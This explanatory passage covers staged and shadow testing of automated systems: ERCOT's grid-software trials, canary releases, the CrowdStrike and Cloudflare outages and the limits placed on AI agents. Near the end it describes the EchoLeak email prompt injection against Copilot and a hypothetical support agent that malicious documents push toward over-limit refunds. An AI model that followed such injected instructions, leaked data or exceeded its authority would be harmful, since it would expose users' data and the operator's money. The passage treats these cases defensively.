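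Suppose the city wants an agent to find a replacement when an ambulance breaks down. During the shadow trial, a human coordinator still finds the replacements. The agent can read the city's systems, but the city records the agent's actions without carrying them out.

| Step | The agent's action | What happens in the shadow trial |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Marks ambulance 7 as out of service | The agent decides on real information, but the fleet list doesn't change |
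| 2 | Looks for a spare vehicle | The list may still show ambulance 7 as available |
| 3 | Reserves ambulance 31 | Nobody reserves it |
| 4 | Asks the depot to equip it | The depot receives no message |
| 5 | Reads the depot's reply | There is no reply |
| 6 | Tells the crew to collect it | The crew hears nothing |
| 7 | Checks that the crew has it | The crew may be in ambulance 28, which the coordinator chose |
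| 8 | Adds ambulance 31 to the dispatch list | The list doesn't change |
| 9 | Books a repair for ambulance 7 | The coordinator may already have booked one |
| 10 | Confirms the replacement and closes the job | Ambulance 31 isn't on the list |

A shadow trial properly tests only the first decision, because from step 2 onwards the agent's plan depends on changes that never took place. The agent might send the depot message again, pick another vehicle or report a fault, and any of these could be a sensible response to what it sees. The city would learn something about how the agent handles silence and contradictory records, but very little about whether it can replace an ambulance.

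Put more formally, the situation *s* after step *t* normally depends on the agent's action *a*:

*s*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ).

In a shadow trial, *s*ₜ₊₁ depends on the coordinator's action rather than the agent's. The trial remains realistic only while the agent and the coordinator do the same things at about the same time. Because small error rates compound, an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time would complete only about 60% of ten-step tasks without a mistake, if its errors are independent. A trial that tests only the first step would suggest a success rate of 95%.

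The city could supply simulated replies. When the agent reserves ambulance 31, a stand-in program confirms the reservation and records it for later steps, so the agent can finish the task with consistent information. But whoever wrote the program decided how the depot would answer. If it always confirms that the vehicle is ready, the agent will never have to deal with a flat battery. The later steps are simulated, even if the original breakdown was real. A capable model may also notice that the replies are artificial and behave differently.

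In one-step comparison, the city gives the agent the real situation that the coordinator has reached before each step, asks for the next action, and compares the answer with what the coordinator did. A hundred ten-step tasks provide 1,000 such comparisons. A different choice isn't necessarily a wrong one, so experts would need to review the disagreements. The larger problem is that the method doesn't test whether the agent can recover from its own mistakes, because every step starts from the situation the coordinator reached. In live use, an agent that reserved the wrong vehicle at step 3 would have to recover from that error at step 4.

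A third option is to test the agent only on work that needs no more than read access. The later steps of the Boston system use the results of earlier ones, but the silent trial could still test the whole chain because the system only had to read notes and produce labels. The city could similarly ask its agent to investigate a breakdown and draft a plan. This would test how well the agent finds and interprets real information, but not how it carries out the plan.

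Read-only access can still leak data. Qi and colleagues describe EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could use a specially written email to make the assistant expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything. If an agent can read private records and send requests to outside websites, its output can leave the trial. The trial boundary has to block those requests as well as changes to the city's own systems.

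### A comparison using simulated robots

In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tried to measure what shadow running adds to earlier tests. They worked with software for a robot arm that grasps, aligns and places objects. For each run of the experiment, they prepared 42 updates, 18 harmless and 24 deliberately faulty. The faults included requiring wider permissions, making the arm retry too often and removing a way to recover from failure.

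The researchers first tested updates in a sandbox, an isolated environment where they could add disturbances such as noise and delays. They then ran each update in shadow mode, where it received the same inputs as the existing software but didn't control the arm. They report that 60% of all detections came from the sandbox and 40% from shadow mode. Only shadow mode caught unstable retrying, at about eight cases per run. It also caught 17 further cases in which an update's behaviour drifted towards breaking the robot's rules or broke them. The sandbox found all the faults in recovery.

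The paper's counts of 48 detections per run for the sandbox and 25 for shadow running would make the shadow share about 34%, not 40%. The paper also mentions some additional shadow detections of software that stalled, without giving a number, and seven of these would bring the share to 40%. Each run had only 24 faulty updates but more than 70 detections, so one update could evidently produce several, and the 40% figure doesn't mean that 40% of bad updates would have escaped the sandbox.

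A more useful figure, the share of activated updates that led to unsafe behaviour, was zero with every safeguard in place and 6.2% without shadow running. Qin and colleagues calculated the 6.2% from recorded runs, and say that repeating some of them gave results within two percentage points.

The experiment ran entirely in PyBullet, a physics simulator, which supplied the robot arm, the objects and the supposedly live inputs. The researchers added random disturbances, but they acknowledge that worn parts, irregular communication delays and people near the robot could cause problems that the simulator doesn't reproduce. The experiment therefore compared a simpler simulation with a richer one, using faults that the researchers had planted. It supports the idea that software can pass isolated tests and still malfunction alongside a working system, but the 60–40 split would probably change with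 a different set of faults.

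## Live trials with the penalties suspended

Testers have to connect a new system to the real process to find out what happens when people and machines carry out its instructions. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's power grid and its wholesale electricity market, did this twice in autumn 2025, letting new market software control the grid for two hours each time. The state's regulator agreed beforehand to suspend a charge that power companies might otherwise have had to pay for following the software's instructions.

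The software is called Real-Time Co-optimization Plus Batteries (RTC+B). ERCOT (2026) expects it to save more than $1 billion a year in wholesale costs. A serious failure could have cost far more, because the grid serves over 27 million customers.

### What the software decides

Every five minutes, ERCOT's dispatch program works out how much electricity each power station and battery should produce. It looks for the cheapest combination of offers that meets demand without overloading the transmission lines. The grid also needs reserves, which are power stations and batteries with capacity to spare in case another station fails or the wind drops. According to Drake (2026), *Real-Time Co-optimization Plus Batteries (RTC+B) Program*, ERCOT used to assign reserves a day ahead, and the real-time program could only schedule energy production around them. The new program sets energy and reserves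 together every five minutes.

In simplified form, it chooses an amount of energy *e* and an amount of reserve *r* from each resource *i*, at offered prices *c* and *k*, so as to minimise

Σ (*c*ᵢ*e*ᵢ + *k*ᵢ*r*ᵢ),

while total energy equals demand, total reserve meets the requirement, and no resource's energy and reserve add up to more than its capacity.

Suppose demand is 150 megawatts (MW) and the grid needs 50 MW of reserve. A 100 MW battery offers energy at $30 per megawatt-hour, a 100 MW gas plant offers it at $80, and neither charges for reserve. If the battery took on the reserve the day before, it can supply only 50 MW of energy and the gas plant must supply 100, which costs $9,500 an hour. If the program can move the reserve to the gas plant, the battery supplies 100 MW and the gas plant 50, and the cost falls to $7,000 an hour.

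Demand changes within five minutes, so a separate program, load frequency control, sends corrections every four seconds to keep the American grid's current alternating at close to 60 times a second. That frequency falls when people use more power than the stations produce, and rises when they use less. If it moves too far from 60, equipment disconnects to avoid damage, which can cause a blackout. Both programs had to work in the new system, and so did the computers and control rooms of the companies that received their instructions.

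### From test messages to the real grid

ERCOT deals with power stations and batteries through firms known as qualified scheduling entities, which submit offers and pass on instructions. About 95 of these firms had to change their systems at the same moment as ERCOT. ERCOT's *Market Trials and Transition Planning Document* (2024) set out stages to prepare them, with a target for the share of firms to complete each stage.

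| Stage in 2025 | What the companies did | Did the new software control the grid? | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions, May–June | Sent offers and operating plans to a test system | No | 95% |
| Telemetry, May–June | Set up new live data signals between their equipment and ERCOT | No | 98% |
| Individual tests, July–August | Followed the new signals with some of their power stations or batteries | Only those resources, by appointment | 98% |
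| Open-loop dispatch, from 7 July | Supplied offers and live data in parallel with the real market, and watched the results | No | 100% |
| Closed-loop dispatch, September–October | Switched all their power stations and batteries to the new system | Yes | 100% |
| Day-ahead market, September–October | Could submit offers to a trial version of the next day's market | No | None, as this was voluntary |

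Companies with power stations or batteries had to take part in every stage except the last. They joined weekly calls, and ERCOT published a scorecard of each company's progress, as it had announced in *RTC+B Market trials begin May 5, 2025* (2025). Mereness (2025) told ERCOT's board in *Real-Time Co-optimization Update* that the companies had collectively kept to schedule in every round.

The percentages were goals rather than strict requirements, so a stage could end with some companies still failing, provided they had plans to deal with the problem. This was reasonable early on, when a company that couldn't send an offer in May had until July to fix the problem. It would have been much riskier in the closed-loop stage, where a company that couldn't follow instructions might disturb the real grid.

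The closed-loop stage therefore had two further exit criteria. ERCOT had to control frequency successfully during the test, and it had to find no issues that would create reliability risks. The plan set no numerical threshold for either. Mereness told the board that ERCOT would use analysis and engineering judgement to decide whether a test had succeeded. ERCOT was judging its own system by a standard that gave it more discretion than the numerical triggers for London's live runs.

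### What ERCOT waived

During the closed-loop tests, the new software controlled the power stations, but the old settlement system still worked out who owed money to whom. Normally, a company can face a Base Point Deviation Charge when its power station strays from its instructed output. Suppose the old system would have told a station to produce 100 MW and the new one told it to produce 80. If the station obeyed the new system, the old one could treat it as 20 MW short and charge the company, even though the station had followed ERCOT's instructions.

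ERCOT couldn't promise to ignore the charge on its own, because state regulations require companies to follow its market rules. At ERCOT's request, the Public Utility Commission of Texas granted an exception so that ERCOT would not have to levy the charge and the companies would not have to pay it.

According to ERCOT's *Live production two-hour test for RTC+B closed-loop frequency control* (2025), the waiver covered only deviations that occurred during the test while a power station or battery was following the new system's instructions. Those instructions were binding, and the companies still had to staff their control rooms and supply accurate data. Because the waiver mainly removed a penalty for cooperating, it probably weakened the companies' incentives less than a general amnesty for mistakes would have.

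It also left them exposed to other losses. In the example, the station sells 20 MW less than it would have under the old system. At a profit of $30 per megawatt-hour, it loses $1,200 over two hours of the test, and lifting the deviation charge doesn't return that money. The trial plan allowed companies to dispute their settlements if the new dispatch had harmed them financially, but ERCOT had not promised to compensate them.

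Households and businesses depended for their protection on how ERCOT ran the tests.

### Safeguards, and the scripted offers

The plan promised companies at least ten business days' notice of a test, and ERCOT announced the October test three weeks ahead. Before the September test, it held three workshops and required each company to name main and backup contacts for telemetry, control software and market submissions. ERCOT's *Support requirements and details leading up to the live production two-hour test* (2025) gives the timetable. Companies had to load their offers and operating plans into the new system by 3pm the day before the test. ERCOT planned to contact companies with problems at 4pm and again at 7pm. On the day of the test, it held an online meeting from 7am to 1pm. The first two hours were for fixing faults, and the remaining four were for the switch to the new system and the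 planned return to the old one, which ERCOT called cutover and cutback. The control room managed the test by hotline. A company could ask in advance for an exception if one of its power stations couldn't comply.

ERCOT could not confine every effect of the trial to its participants. While the new software ran the grid, the public dashboards and reports kept showing data from the old system. Before the October test, ERCOT warned everyone in the market that these figures would be wrong, but a trader who missed the warning could have acted on them without taking part in the trial.

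The most important safeguard was a set of rules for companies' offers. ERCOT wanted the two systems to issue identical instructions, so that power stations would barely notice the change. It told companies to submit the same energy prices and quantities to both systems and to keep their reserve offers within what it called a "$0/$2,000 offer guardrail". ERCOT probably wanted low prices on capacity that already held reserves and very high prices on the rest, which would make the new program unlikely to move the reserves.

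This made the tests much safer. If the new software went wrong, the error would show up as a difference from a familiar pattern, and returning to the old system would change output only slightly. But the new system was built to move reserves between power stations when that was cheaper, as in the example of the battery and the gas plant. Aligned offers gave it few chances to do this, even though it was controlling a real grid.

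ERCOT tried to fill this gap with other trials. In the open-loop trials, companies could change their offers and see how the program responded. Two weeks before the October test, ERCOT also held a three-hour session for unscripted offers of both energy and reserves, with support staff on hand. ERCOT called this session "simulation only" because no power station acted on the results. The tests with real dispatch used scripted offers, so companies first combined unscripted offers with real dispatch at go-live.

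### The two tests

The new system was in control from 10:35 to 12:35 on 11 September. ERCOT reported that companies had sent accurate data and offers and followed the instructions, and that the control room had kept frequency under control throughout. Yes Energy, a market-data company, put participation at 100%.

After the September test, ERCOT changed the settings of its frequency control, and both it and the companies had issues to retest. In its waiver request, ERCOT had planned both tests for September, but the second took place on 30 October, seven weeks after the first, which gave everyone more time for repairs. In the December board update, Mereness reported that frequency control and the companies' performance had improved, and that the October test had revealed no new issues.

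These results are good evidence that ERCOT and the companies could switch systems together, exchange data and hold the frequency for two hours. They are weaker evidence of how the systems would perform in unusual conditions. Both tests ran on a Thursday between 10:35 and 12:35, so neither covered the evening, when solar output fades and other power stations have to make up the difference. Together the tests covered four hours, or 48 five-minute dispatch runs.

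Since the spring, ERCOT had also been running its own tests of complete operating days, from companies' offers through to their bills. Parakkuth (2025) showed in *Real-Time Co-Optimization Implementation Update* that priority defects fell from 239 after the September test to 31 by 15 November, of which seven were critical. ERCOT expected to resolve the critical defects and most of the others by 21 November, but it had already confirmed the launch date on 5 November.

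ERCOT (2025) had brought the switch forward from mid-2026, citing the maturity of the programme. Operators could delay it by a week if the weather looked bad.

### What surfaced after go-live

ERCOT switched over at midnight between 4 and 5 December, according to ERCOT's *RTC+B* (2025). The 95 companies moved their telemetry in under five minutes. Redirecting their market submissions took almost two hours, but ERCOT had expected this and required them to send offers to both systems in the meantime.

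The grid stayed stable. Two generating units failed in the first 48 hours, but frequency recovered within 15 minutes. On the afternoon of 6 December, wind and solar power fell below forecast, so ERCOT called on 1,415 MW of reserve for an hour and a half. The new system coped with this shortfall, which the late-morning tests could easily have missed.

The errors that appeared were mostly in the market calculations. ERCOT's price-checking tools found a fault of about $1 per megawatt-hour in the day-ahead market, and programmers fixed it the next day. Companies could skip the day-ahead part of the trials, and Yes Energy noted that fewer had taken part in it. Greater participation might have exposed the fault sooner, though ERCOT's account doesn't give the fault's cause.

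A more stubborn fault affected trades in reserves. One company can buy another's obligation to provide reserves, and the trade counts once both have confirmed it. As ERCOT's *Software Issue Identified Impacting Ancillary Service Trades* (2025) explains, the new market system failed to pass some confirmed trades on to other programs. ERCOT fixed the software on the morning of 10 December, but by then the missing trades had caused several different problems:

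- The first bills for 5 and 6 December used incomplete records. ERCOT's *Software Issue Impacting Certain Ancillary Service Trades* (2026) reports that it issued corrected statements on 9 January.
- Some charges for 8 December could have been wrong, but ERCOT recalculated the companies' shares before billing them.
- The dispatch program set incorrect limits on the reserves that some companies could provide themselves. This mostly affected two companies, over roughly four and a half days.

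The last problem lasted for more than 1,300 dispatch runs. In January ERCOT announced that it couldn't correct the real-time prices for those days because it couldn't determine what the accurate prices would have been. The same software fault had caused the billing errors, but ERCOT could compensate only for those. Reserve trades, like day-ahead offers, had belonged to the voluntary part of the trials. The closed-loop tests could not have produced a wrong bill from the new system because the old system settled the money during those tests.

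ERCOT's *Tuning of Optimization Solver Configurations for SCED under RTC+B* (2026) describes another fault, in which the dispatch program failed to find the cheapest solution in some intervals. Some power stations or batteries didn't get the output or reserve award that would have earned them the most, although nothing prevented it. In rare cases, the program treated a transmission line as full when it still had room.

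ERCOT and its supplier traced this to settings in the program that solves the optimisation problem. Such a program stops searching when it can show that its answer is within a set tolerance of the best possible one. The original tolerance was one part in 10,000, so on a total cost of $1 million the program could stop up to $100 from the optimum. An error of that size hardly matters to the grid as a whole, but it may fall on one battery owner. On 8 January ERCOT tightened the tolerance to one part in ten million, or ten cents in the same example, and switched to a different solving method. It was still investigating what had gone wrong with the original method. The aligned offers probably made this fault harder to find during the closed-loop tests, since they gave the program fewer close choices to get wrong.

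ERCOT also broke some of its own market rules. At the December board meeting, Mereness reported that it was filing five violations with the state regulator, along with plans to correct them. Parakkuth's mid-November figures had included four potential violations, to be filed after go-live, so ERCOT seems to have known about most of them beforehand and judged them tolerable. That may have been the right decision, but the exit criteria for the closed-loop stage covered only participation, frequency and reliability, so a breach of the market rules could not stop the launch unless it also threatened the grid.

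Smaller corrections followed. On 19 December, ERCOT amended its earlier notices about which rule changes had taken effect. It also scheduled another software release for 29 January (ERCOT, 2026).

Companies also behaved differently once the market was real. Grid Status' *RTC+B, 60 Days Later in ERCOT* (2026) found that battery owners raised their average offer prices for every type of reserve on go-live day. They were presumably worried about committing capacity to reserves and then missing a jump in energy prices caused by a fault in the new market. As a result, gas turbines supplied some of the reserves that batteries usually supplied. ERCOT could not have seen this reaction in the closed-loop tests, because it had told the companies what to offer.

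### The first winter storm

Seven weeks after go-live, Winter Storm Fern brought severe cold to Texas. On the evening of 25 January, ERCOT issued an emergency notice after it lost generation and had trouble with transmission lines around San Antonio and Houston. Demand peaked at 75,572 MW the next day (ERCOT, 2026). Juan Arteaga of the analytics firm Enverus told Energy Risk that people had expected widespread blackouts, which did not happen (*Ercot reforms ace winter but Iran conflict and summer pose bigger test*).

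The storm was a useful test of whether the new system would fail under pressure, but it doesn't show that the system prevented blackouts. The old market had handled a higher January peak, 77,482 MW, a year earlier. Texas had also increased its battery capacity since then, from 8 gigawatts to 14.

The effect on prices is just as hard to isolate. For one slow type of reserve, the average day-ahead price had fallen to $3.05 per megawatt-hour before the change. It rose to $5.30 in December and January ($3.72 without the storm days) and dropped to $1.51 in February. Robert LaFaso of Ascend Analytics, who supplied the figures, pointed out that nobody can know what prices would have been under the old market. Drake found that transmission limits affected dispatch less often than in November, which fits what ERCOT expected. But weather and demand also changed after November, not just the software.

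Market participants told Energy Risk that high summer demand would be the real test. ERCOT's record demand, 85,508 MW in August 2023, is 13% above the January peak.

### Warnings instead of fines

ERCOT's waiver protected companies that had months to prepare and had staff on the phone during the tests. Many cities use a simpler waiver to protect drivers, who may not know that a trial is under way. When cities install cameras to catch speeding or driving in bus lanes, they often begin with a warning period, in which the system identifies offenders as usual but drivers receive a warning instead of a fine.

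A warning period is close to a shadow trial, because suspending the fine removes most of the output's effect. But the recipient of a warning letter does see the output, and may know that the camera misread the number plate or that the car was sold a month ago. Recipients are therefore well placed to spot faults anywhere in the chain, from the camera to the vehicle register and the post.

However, the city shouldn't rely on complaints to measure the error rate. Suppose it sends 10,000 warnings and 1% are wrong. If only a fifth of the 100 people wrongly accused complain, because the letter carries no fine, the city will hear of 20 errors and might put the rate at 0.2%. If staff check a random 1,000 warnings by hand, they should find about ten errors, or roughly 1%. They would also need to check some footage that produced no warning, since drivers rarely report that a camera missed them.

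ERCOT's waiver covered a single charge for two tests, and the companies returned to the old system after each one. Camera warning periods often last a fixed 30 or 60 days, and then fines begin. To make the end of the warning period a stage gate, a city would have to decide what error rate would postpone the fines, and measure the cameras' error rate before the period ends.

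## Small and reversible rollouts

ERCOT ended each of its closed-loop tests by returning control of the grid to the old software. Software companies also rely on rollback, usually together with a canary release, but restoring the old version doesn't always undo what the new one did.

### What can be undone

An effect is fully reversible if someone can restore the old state in time for everyone affected. Suppose a setting in the city's new ambulance dispatch program gives chest pain too low a priority. An administrator can correct the setting in seconds, but that is too late for a patient who has already waited an hour for a crew.

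| Effect | Can anyone restore the old state? | In time? | For everyone affected? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A changed setting | Yes | Yes, if someone notices before the setting affects a case | Yes | Restorable |
| A wrong charge | The money, but not what the customer missed by not having it | Often | Only for customers the company can identify | Compensable |
| A disclosed medical record | No, because the recipient has read it | No | No | Irreversible |
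| An injury | Sometimes in part, through treatment | No | No | Irreversible |

The class can change with time. If a company cancels a wrong charge before the bank processes it, the customer loses nothing. If the company refunds the charge a week later, the customer may already have missed a rent payment, and the refund won't cover the landlord's late fee.

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a similar scale for the actions of AI agents. R0 actions have no effect outside the system, R1 actions can be reversed automatically, R2 actions take effort or compensation to reverse, and R3 actions are irreversible. The operator classifies each action in advance and chooses the lowest class that requires a person's approval.

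### How a canary release works

Engineers start by choosing the first users. Cloudflare (2026), which carries and protects traffic for other companies' websites, sends new software to its own employees' traffic first, then to customers on its free plan, then to growing shares of the rest. This keeps early faults away from the customers who depend on the service most. But employees and free customers may not use the features that large customers pay for, so the release also needs a stage with a random sample of ordinary users. *Testing doesn't stop at staging* (2020), a guide from Gremlin, which sells reliability-testing tools, gives 2% and 10% of traffic as examples of a small canary.

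The engineers then compare the canary with a control group of similar users still on the old version. If 2% of requests fail in the canary and 1.9% fail in the control group, the new version probably isn't the main cause. Comparing the canary with the previous day would be less reliable, because traffic changes from day to day and a fault at a supplier can affect both versions.

Before the release, the engineers also set the trigger for rollback, such as an error rate twice that of the control group. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) warns against repeatedly checking an ordinary confidence interval during a canary. The interval's stated error rate assumes a single look at a sample of fixed size. Engineers who check every minute and act the first time the result seems clear will make more mistakes than that rate suggests. They can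 use statistical methods designed for repeated checks, or set a simple limit such as 50 failed requests. Someone needs explicit authority to stop the canary, unless software does it automatically.

If nothing trips the trigger, the engineers widen the release and wait again. The later stages matter because some faults appear only under heavy load. HealthCare.gov's excessive database requests, for example, might have done little harm with 1% of the launch-day visitors.

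Some companies instead use a blue-green deployment, which Gremlin also describes. They run two identical production environments, install the new version in the idle one, and then switch all users to it. The release is easy to reverse because the old environment is still there, but it isn't small, since every user gets the new version at once.

### Failures before recovery

A simple formula estimates how much a canary limits the damage:

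failures before recovery = request rate × share exposed × failure rate × time to detect and roll back.

Suppose a service receives 1,000 requests a second and sends 1% of them to a new version that fails on 2% of requests. If engineers need ten minutes to notice the fault and restore the old version, users experience

1,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 × 600 = 120 failures.

With a full release, the same fault causes 12,000.

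The hundredfold difference holds only if detection takes equally long in both cases, and a fault that affects fewer people often takes longer to notice. Suppose an alarm goes off after 50 failures, and rollback then takes five minutes. In the canary, failures occur once every five seconds, so the alarm takes a little over four minutes and another 60 requests fail during the rollback, for a total of 110. In a full release, the alarm goes off after 2.5 seconds, but 6,000 more requests fail during the rollback, for a total of 6,050. The canary still prevents most of the harm, but the full release now causes 55 times as many failures, not 100 times.

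### Three updates that skipped the stages

CrowdStrike sells a security program, called a sensor, that runs on its customers' computers. The company's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two ways of updating it. New versions of the sensor software went first to CrowdStrike's own staff, then to early adopters, and then to everyone else, though customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Smaller files, containing patterns of suspicious behaviour for the sensor to look for, passed automatic checks and then went out without stages.

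At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released one of these files, and Windows computers that received it crashed. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the new patterns used 21 inputs, but the sensor supplied only 20. When the sensor tried to read the 21st, it read past the end of its data and crashed Windows.

The mismatch dated from February. It had done no harm because every earlier pattern, like the automated test cases, accepted any value for the 21st input, so the sensor had never needed to read it. CrowdStrike had released four sets of these patterns in March and April without trouble, and it cited those releases among its reasons for trusting the July file. They were good evidence about the inputs the earlier patterns used, but they had not tested the 21st.

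A canary release would almost certainly have exposed the fault. Computers crashed the next time Windows notified the sensor of a certain kind of communication between programs, so a few of CrowdStrike's own computers would probably have failed soon after receiving the file.

Cloudflare had a similar gap. It released software in stages, but changes to configuration, the settings and data that the software uses, reached the whole network within seconds. One configuration file listed the traits of web traffic that a machine-learning model used to tell bots from people. According to Cloudflare's report on its November 2025 outage (Cloudflare, 2025), a database query rebuilt this file every five minutes, and each new copy went to every server. On 18 November, engineers changed the database's access permissions, and the query began to return duplicate rows. The file normally listed about 60 traits,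 but the duplicates pushed it past the limit of 200 set in the servers' software, and the software failed.

The engineers were introducing the database change gradually, which made the fault harder to diagnose. A query produced a bad file only when it ran on an updated part of the database, so the network failed, recovered and failed again, and Cloudflare at first suspected an attack. Although the database change was gradual, its effects on the network were sudden. If Cloudflare had sent each new file to 1% of its servers first, only those servers would have failed, and engineers would have had an obvious reason to suspect the file. A canary like this can shorten recovery as well as reduce the number of users exposed.

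The next outage came 17 days later. Cloudflare was gradually raising a memory limit to protect customers from a newly disclosed vulnerability, but an internal testing tool couldn't handle the new limit. Because the tool had no effect on customers' traffic, engineers turned it off through the global configuration system, which doesn't release changes in stages. They used a kill switch designed to disable faulty rules quickly. Nobody had used it on this type of rule before, and it triggered an old bug in one version of the software that handles web requests. Cloudflare (2025) reported that the affected websites accounted for about 28% of its web traffic and that nearly all requests to them failed.

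| | CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Cloudflare, November 2025 | Cloudflare, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released in stages | Sensor software | The change to database permissions | The new memory limit |
| Sent everywhere at once | A file of attack patterns | A file for detecting bots | The command that turned off a testing tool |
| Time until the company withdrew the faulty change | 78 minutes | About three hours after the first errors | About 25 minutes |
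| Time until service was back to normal | About ten days for 99% of sensors | More than five and a half hours | About 25 minutes |

In the December outage, Cloudflare's customers lost the equivalent of about seven minutes of the whole network's traffic (28% of traffic for 25 minutes). If the command had reached 1% of traffic first and the response had taken just as long, they would have lost about four seconds' worth. In both outages, automatic monitoring detected the problem within about three minutes, and most of the damage occurred while engineers were finding and withdrawing the change.

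Cloudflare's planned fixes after its November outage included more global kill switches. A working kill switch shortens recovery, but using one also changes the live system. In December, no emergency required that change to take effect everywhere at once.

### What the companies changed

CrowdStrike added the missing checks on the number of inputs. It also changed its release system so that new patterns pass a canary test and then move through increasingly large groups of computers, with time at each stage to collect data. Customers can now choose when and where they receive the files.

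Cloudflare already had plans to stage its configuration changes when the December outage occurred, but it didn't finish the work until April 2026. According to Cloudflare, a new system called Snapstone packages configuration changes, releases them gradually, monitors the results and rolls them back automatically if something goes wrong. Cloudflare says the completed work would have avoided both outages, which is plausible because both faults produced errors almost immediately.

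Both companies had used the faster route because they were competing with attackers, and every stage leaves some customers without the latest protection for longer. If a release has four stages and waits 15 minutes after each of the first three, the last customers receive it 45 minutes late. For most security updates, that delay seems acceptable if it catches a fault that crashes computers immediately. Staging is harder to apply to a file that changes every five minutes, because each stage could last only a minute or so. Cloudflare says only that its configuration changes go out gradually "in most cases".

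### Where the formula misleads

The formula works best for faults that engineers notice quickly. Suppose the 2% of failures in the earlier example are small overcharges that customers discover on their monthly statements. If the service stays at 1% exposure for 30 days, the canary produces 518,400 wrong charges instead of 120. The company would probably have seen no errors, widened the release after a day and produced far more wrong charges.

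The measure that triggers rollback can also miss a fault. During Cloudflare's November outage, websites on the newer version of its request-handling software returned errors. Websites on the older version kept working, but that version gave every visitor a bot score of zero. Cloudflare acknowledges that customers who used the scores to block bots would have blocked many real people. A canary that counted only server errors would have classed the older version as healthy.

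Recovering from a faulty update can take much longer than withdrawing it. CrowdStrike withdrew its file at 05:27, which protected computers that hadn't yet received it but didn't restore those that had crashed. According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), just over 97% of Windows sensors were back online on 24 July, and about 99% on 29 July. The sensor loads early when a computer starts, so many of the crashed machines probably had no chance to download a correction, which was the normal way to repair them.

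Cloudflare had a related problem during its November outage. Most customers couldn't log in to its control panel because the login page depended on a service that was down. Its engineers also used Cloudflare's own products to reach their repair tools. The company has since created backup access for 18 important services, and more than 200 staff practised using it in April 2026. Its servers are also supposed to reject configuration they can't read and keep the last working copy. This form of rollback is particularly robust because the server doesn't need to receive a command.

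The share of traffic exposed to a change can also be misleading. A service may send only 1% of requests to a new version, but if both versions use the same database, a faulty command could delete everyone's records. Cloudflare has begun to run separate copies of some services for different groups of customers, which makes a fault less likely to spread from one group to another.

Finally, the formula counts failures but doesn't measure their severity. As with the misprioritised ambulance calls, a smaller trial doesn't make any single failure milder. If new infusion pump software could deliver a fatal dose, the hospital would need a separate mechanism that limits the dose regardless of the software's commands, before connecting even one patient.

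### Limiting what an agent can do

An AI agent can cause several kinds of harm from a single request, because it may send messages, change records and move money. If a trial goes wrong, the operator can restore the agent's previous model and instructions, but this will not recall the emails it sent or reverse the payments it made.

Lonkar therefore proposes limiting more than the agent's share of traffic. The operator can also limit which users the agent serves, which tools it may use and how often, which data it can reach, how long it runs and how much it may spend. Removing the email tool prevents an entire type of harm, while a spending limit caps losses from direct payments even if the operator has badly underestimated the failure rate. For example, a 30-day trial with a limit of $1,000 a day can lose at most $30,000 this way.

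The right combination depends on what the agent does. Lonkar suggests that a small share of traffic may be enough for an agent that only summarises documents. If an agent can change records or start processes in other systems, a shadow trial or human approval may be safer than letting it act freely.

Lonkar focuses mainly on agents that modify their own instructions, memory or tools. Such an agent should not change itself during the canary, because the operator would then be monitoring a different version from the one that passed the earlier tests. Rollback is also more complicated for an agent with persistent memory. The operator may have to restore an earlier copy of the memory as well as the old instructions, or the restored version will keep using information that the faulty one recorded.

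Srivastava designs a trial for a hypothetical customer-support agent that answers questions and can issue refunds up to a limit. One danger is that the agent will read a document containing malicious instructions and try to issue a refund above the limit. In the first set of made-up test results, three of 20 such documents cause the agent to do this. The agent's reply to the customer may still look reasonable, so a test that scored only replies could miss the problem.

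None of 25 forced attempts to complete an over-limit refund succeeds, but so few attempts can't rule out a success rate as high as 13.7%, and the company's maximum is 10%. The company therefore adds an independent check on its server, which rejects over-limit refunds whatever the agent requests. A reviewer from outside the team then makes 60 attempts. The malicious documents can still lead the agent to request large refunds, but none goes through, and the upper bound on the success rate falls to 6%. Another server control restricts the agent to the logged-in customer's data, and none of 60 attempts to get around it succeeds.

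The company then begins a 30-day pilot on 5% of support tickets, while people still approve refunds. Its permission to run the pilot ends early if an over-limit refund goes through, if a weekly monitoring drill fails, or if the company changes the version of the model, the refund tool or the server check.

The 5% limit provides less protection than it seems to. If the company assigns tickets at random, an attacker who submits 20 of them has about a 64% chance of reaching the agent at least once. Where a serious harm remains possible, Srivastava's rules require, in addition to a percentage limit, a control outside the model that blocks the route to that harm and evidence that the control works. The control matters most for customers' data, because Srivastava classes a wrong refund as partly reversible but the disclosure of someone else's account as irreversible.

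Even the improved test results would be weak support for a wider release. At a 6% success rate, six of every 100 forced attempts would get through, and Srivastava says general use would require a much stricter limit. Every result in the example is invented, so it shows how to apply the rules but not whether they make real deployments safer. Lonkar's proposal hasn't been tested on a real agent either. His experiment simulates the statistical test for accepting updates, so it provides no evidence about the canary stage.

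There is also little evidence from working systems. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 22 systems that use language models to help run online services. Fourteen only gave advice or analysed the data they received, and six could investigate but not change anything. Only two could change the service they worked on, and neither had gone through a controlled comparison in production.

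STRATUS can undo its own repairs, but its safety guarantee holds only if nobody else changes the system at the same time. If someone does, undoing a repair could also erase their work. Nissist carries out only the actions its predefined tools support and passes the rest to engineers.

Zhao and colleagues found the strongest production evidence in Narya, a system that predicts failures in computing services and acts to prevent them. Its operators measured the results over 15 months. Narya isn't one of the 22 language-model systems, and it chooses from a small set of actions under strict conditions, which made its effects much easier to measure.

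Zhao and colleagues recommend that operators first give an agent actions that are frequent, reversible and automatically checkable. Operators should check the outcome itself, because a tool can report success when the problem remains. A company testing a refund agent would check that the customer's account received the amount owed, instead of relying on a message that the refund succeeded. If the agent's tools or data change substantially, Zhao and colleagues would withdraw its authority to act and return it to a shadow trial until it passes new tests.

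## How much a trial without failures proves

A trial without failures shows only that failure rates above a certain level are unlikely. That level depends mainly on the trial's exposure. Suppose the city's dispatch program handles 1,000 calls without sending a crew to the wrong address, and the city is considering a next stage of 10,000 calls.

### The rule of three

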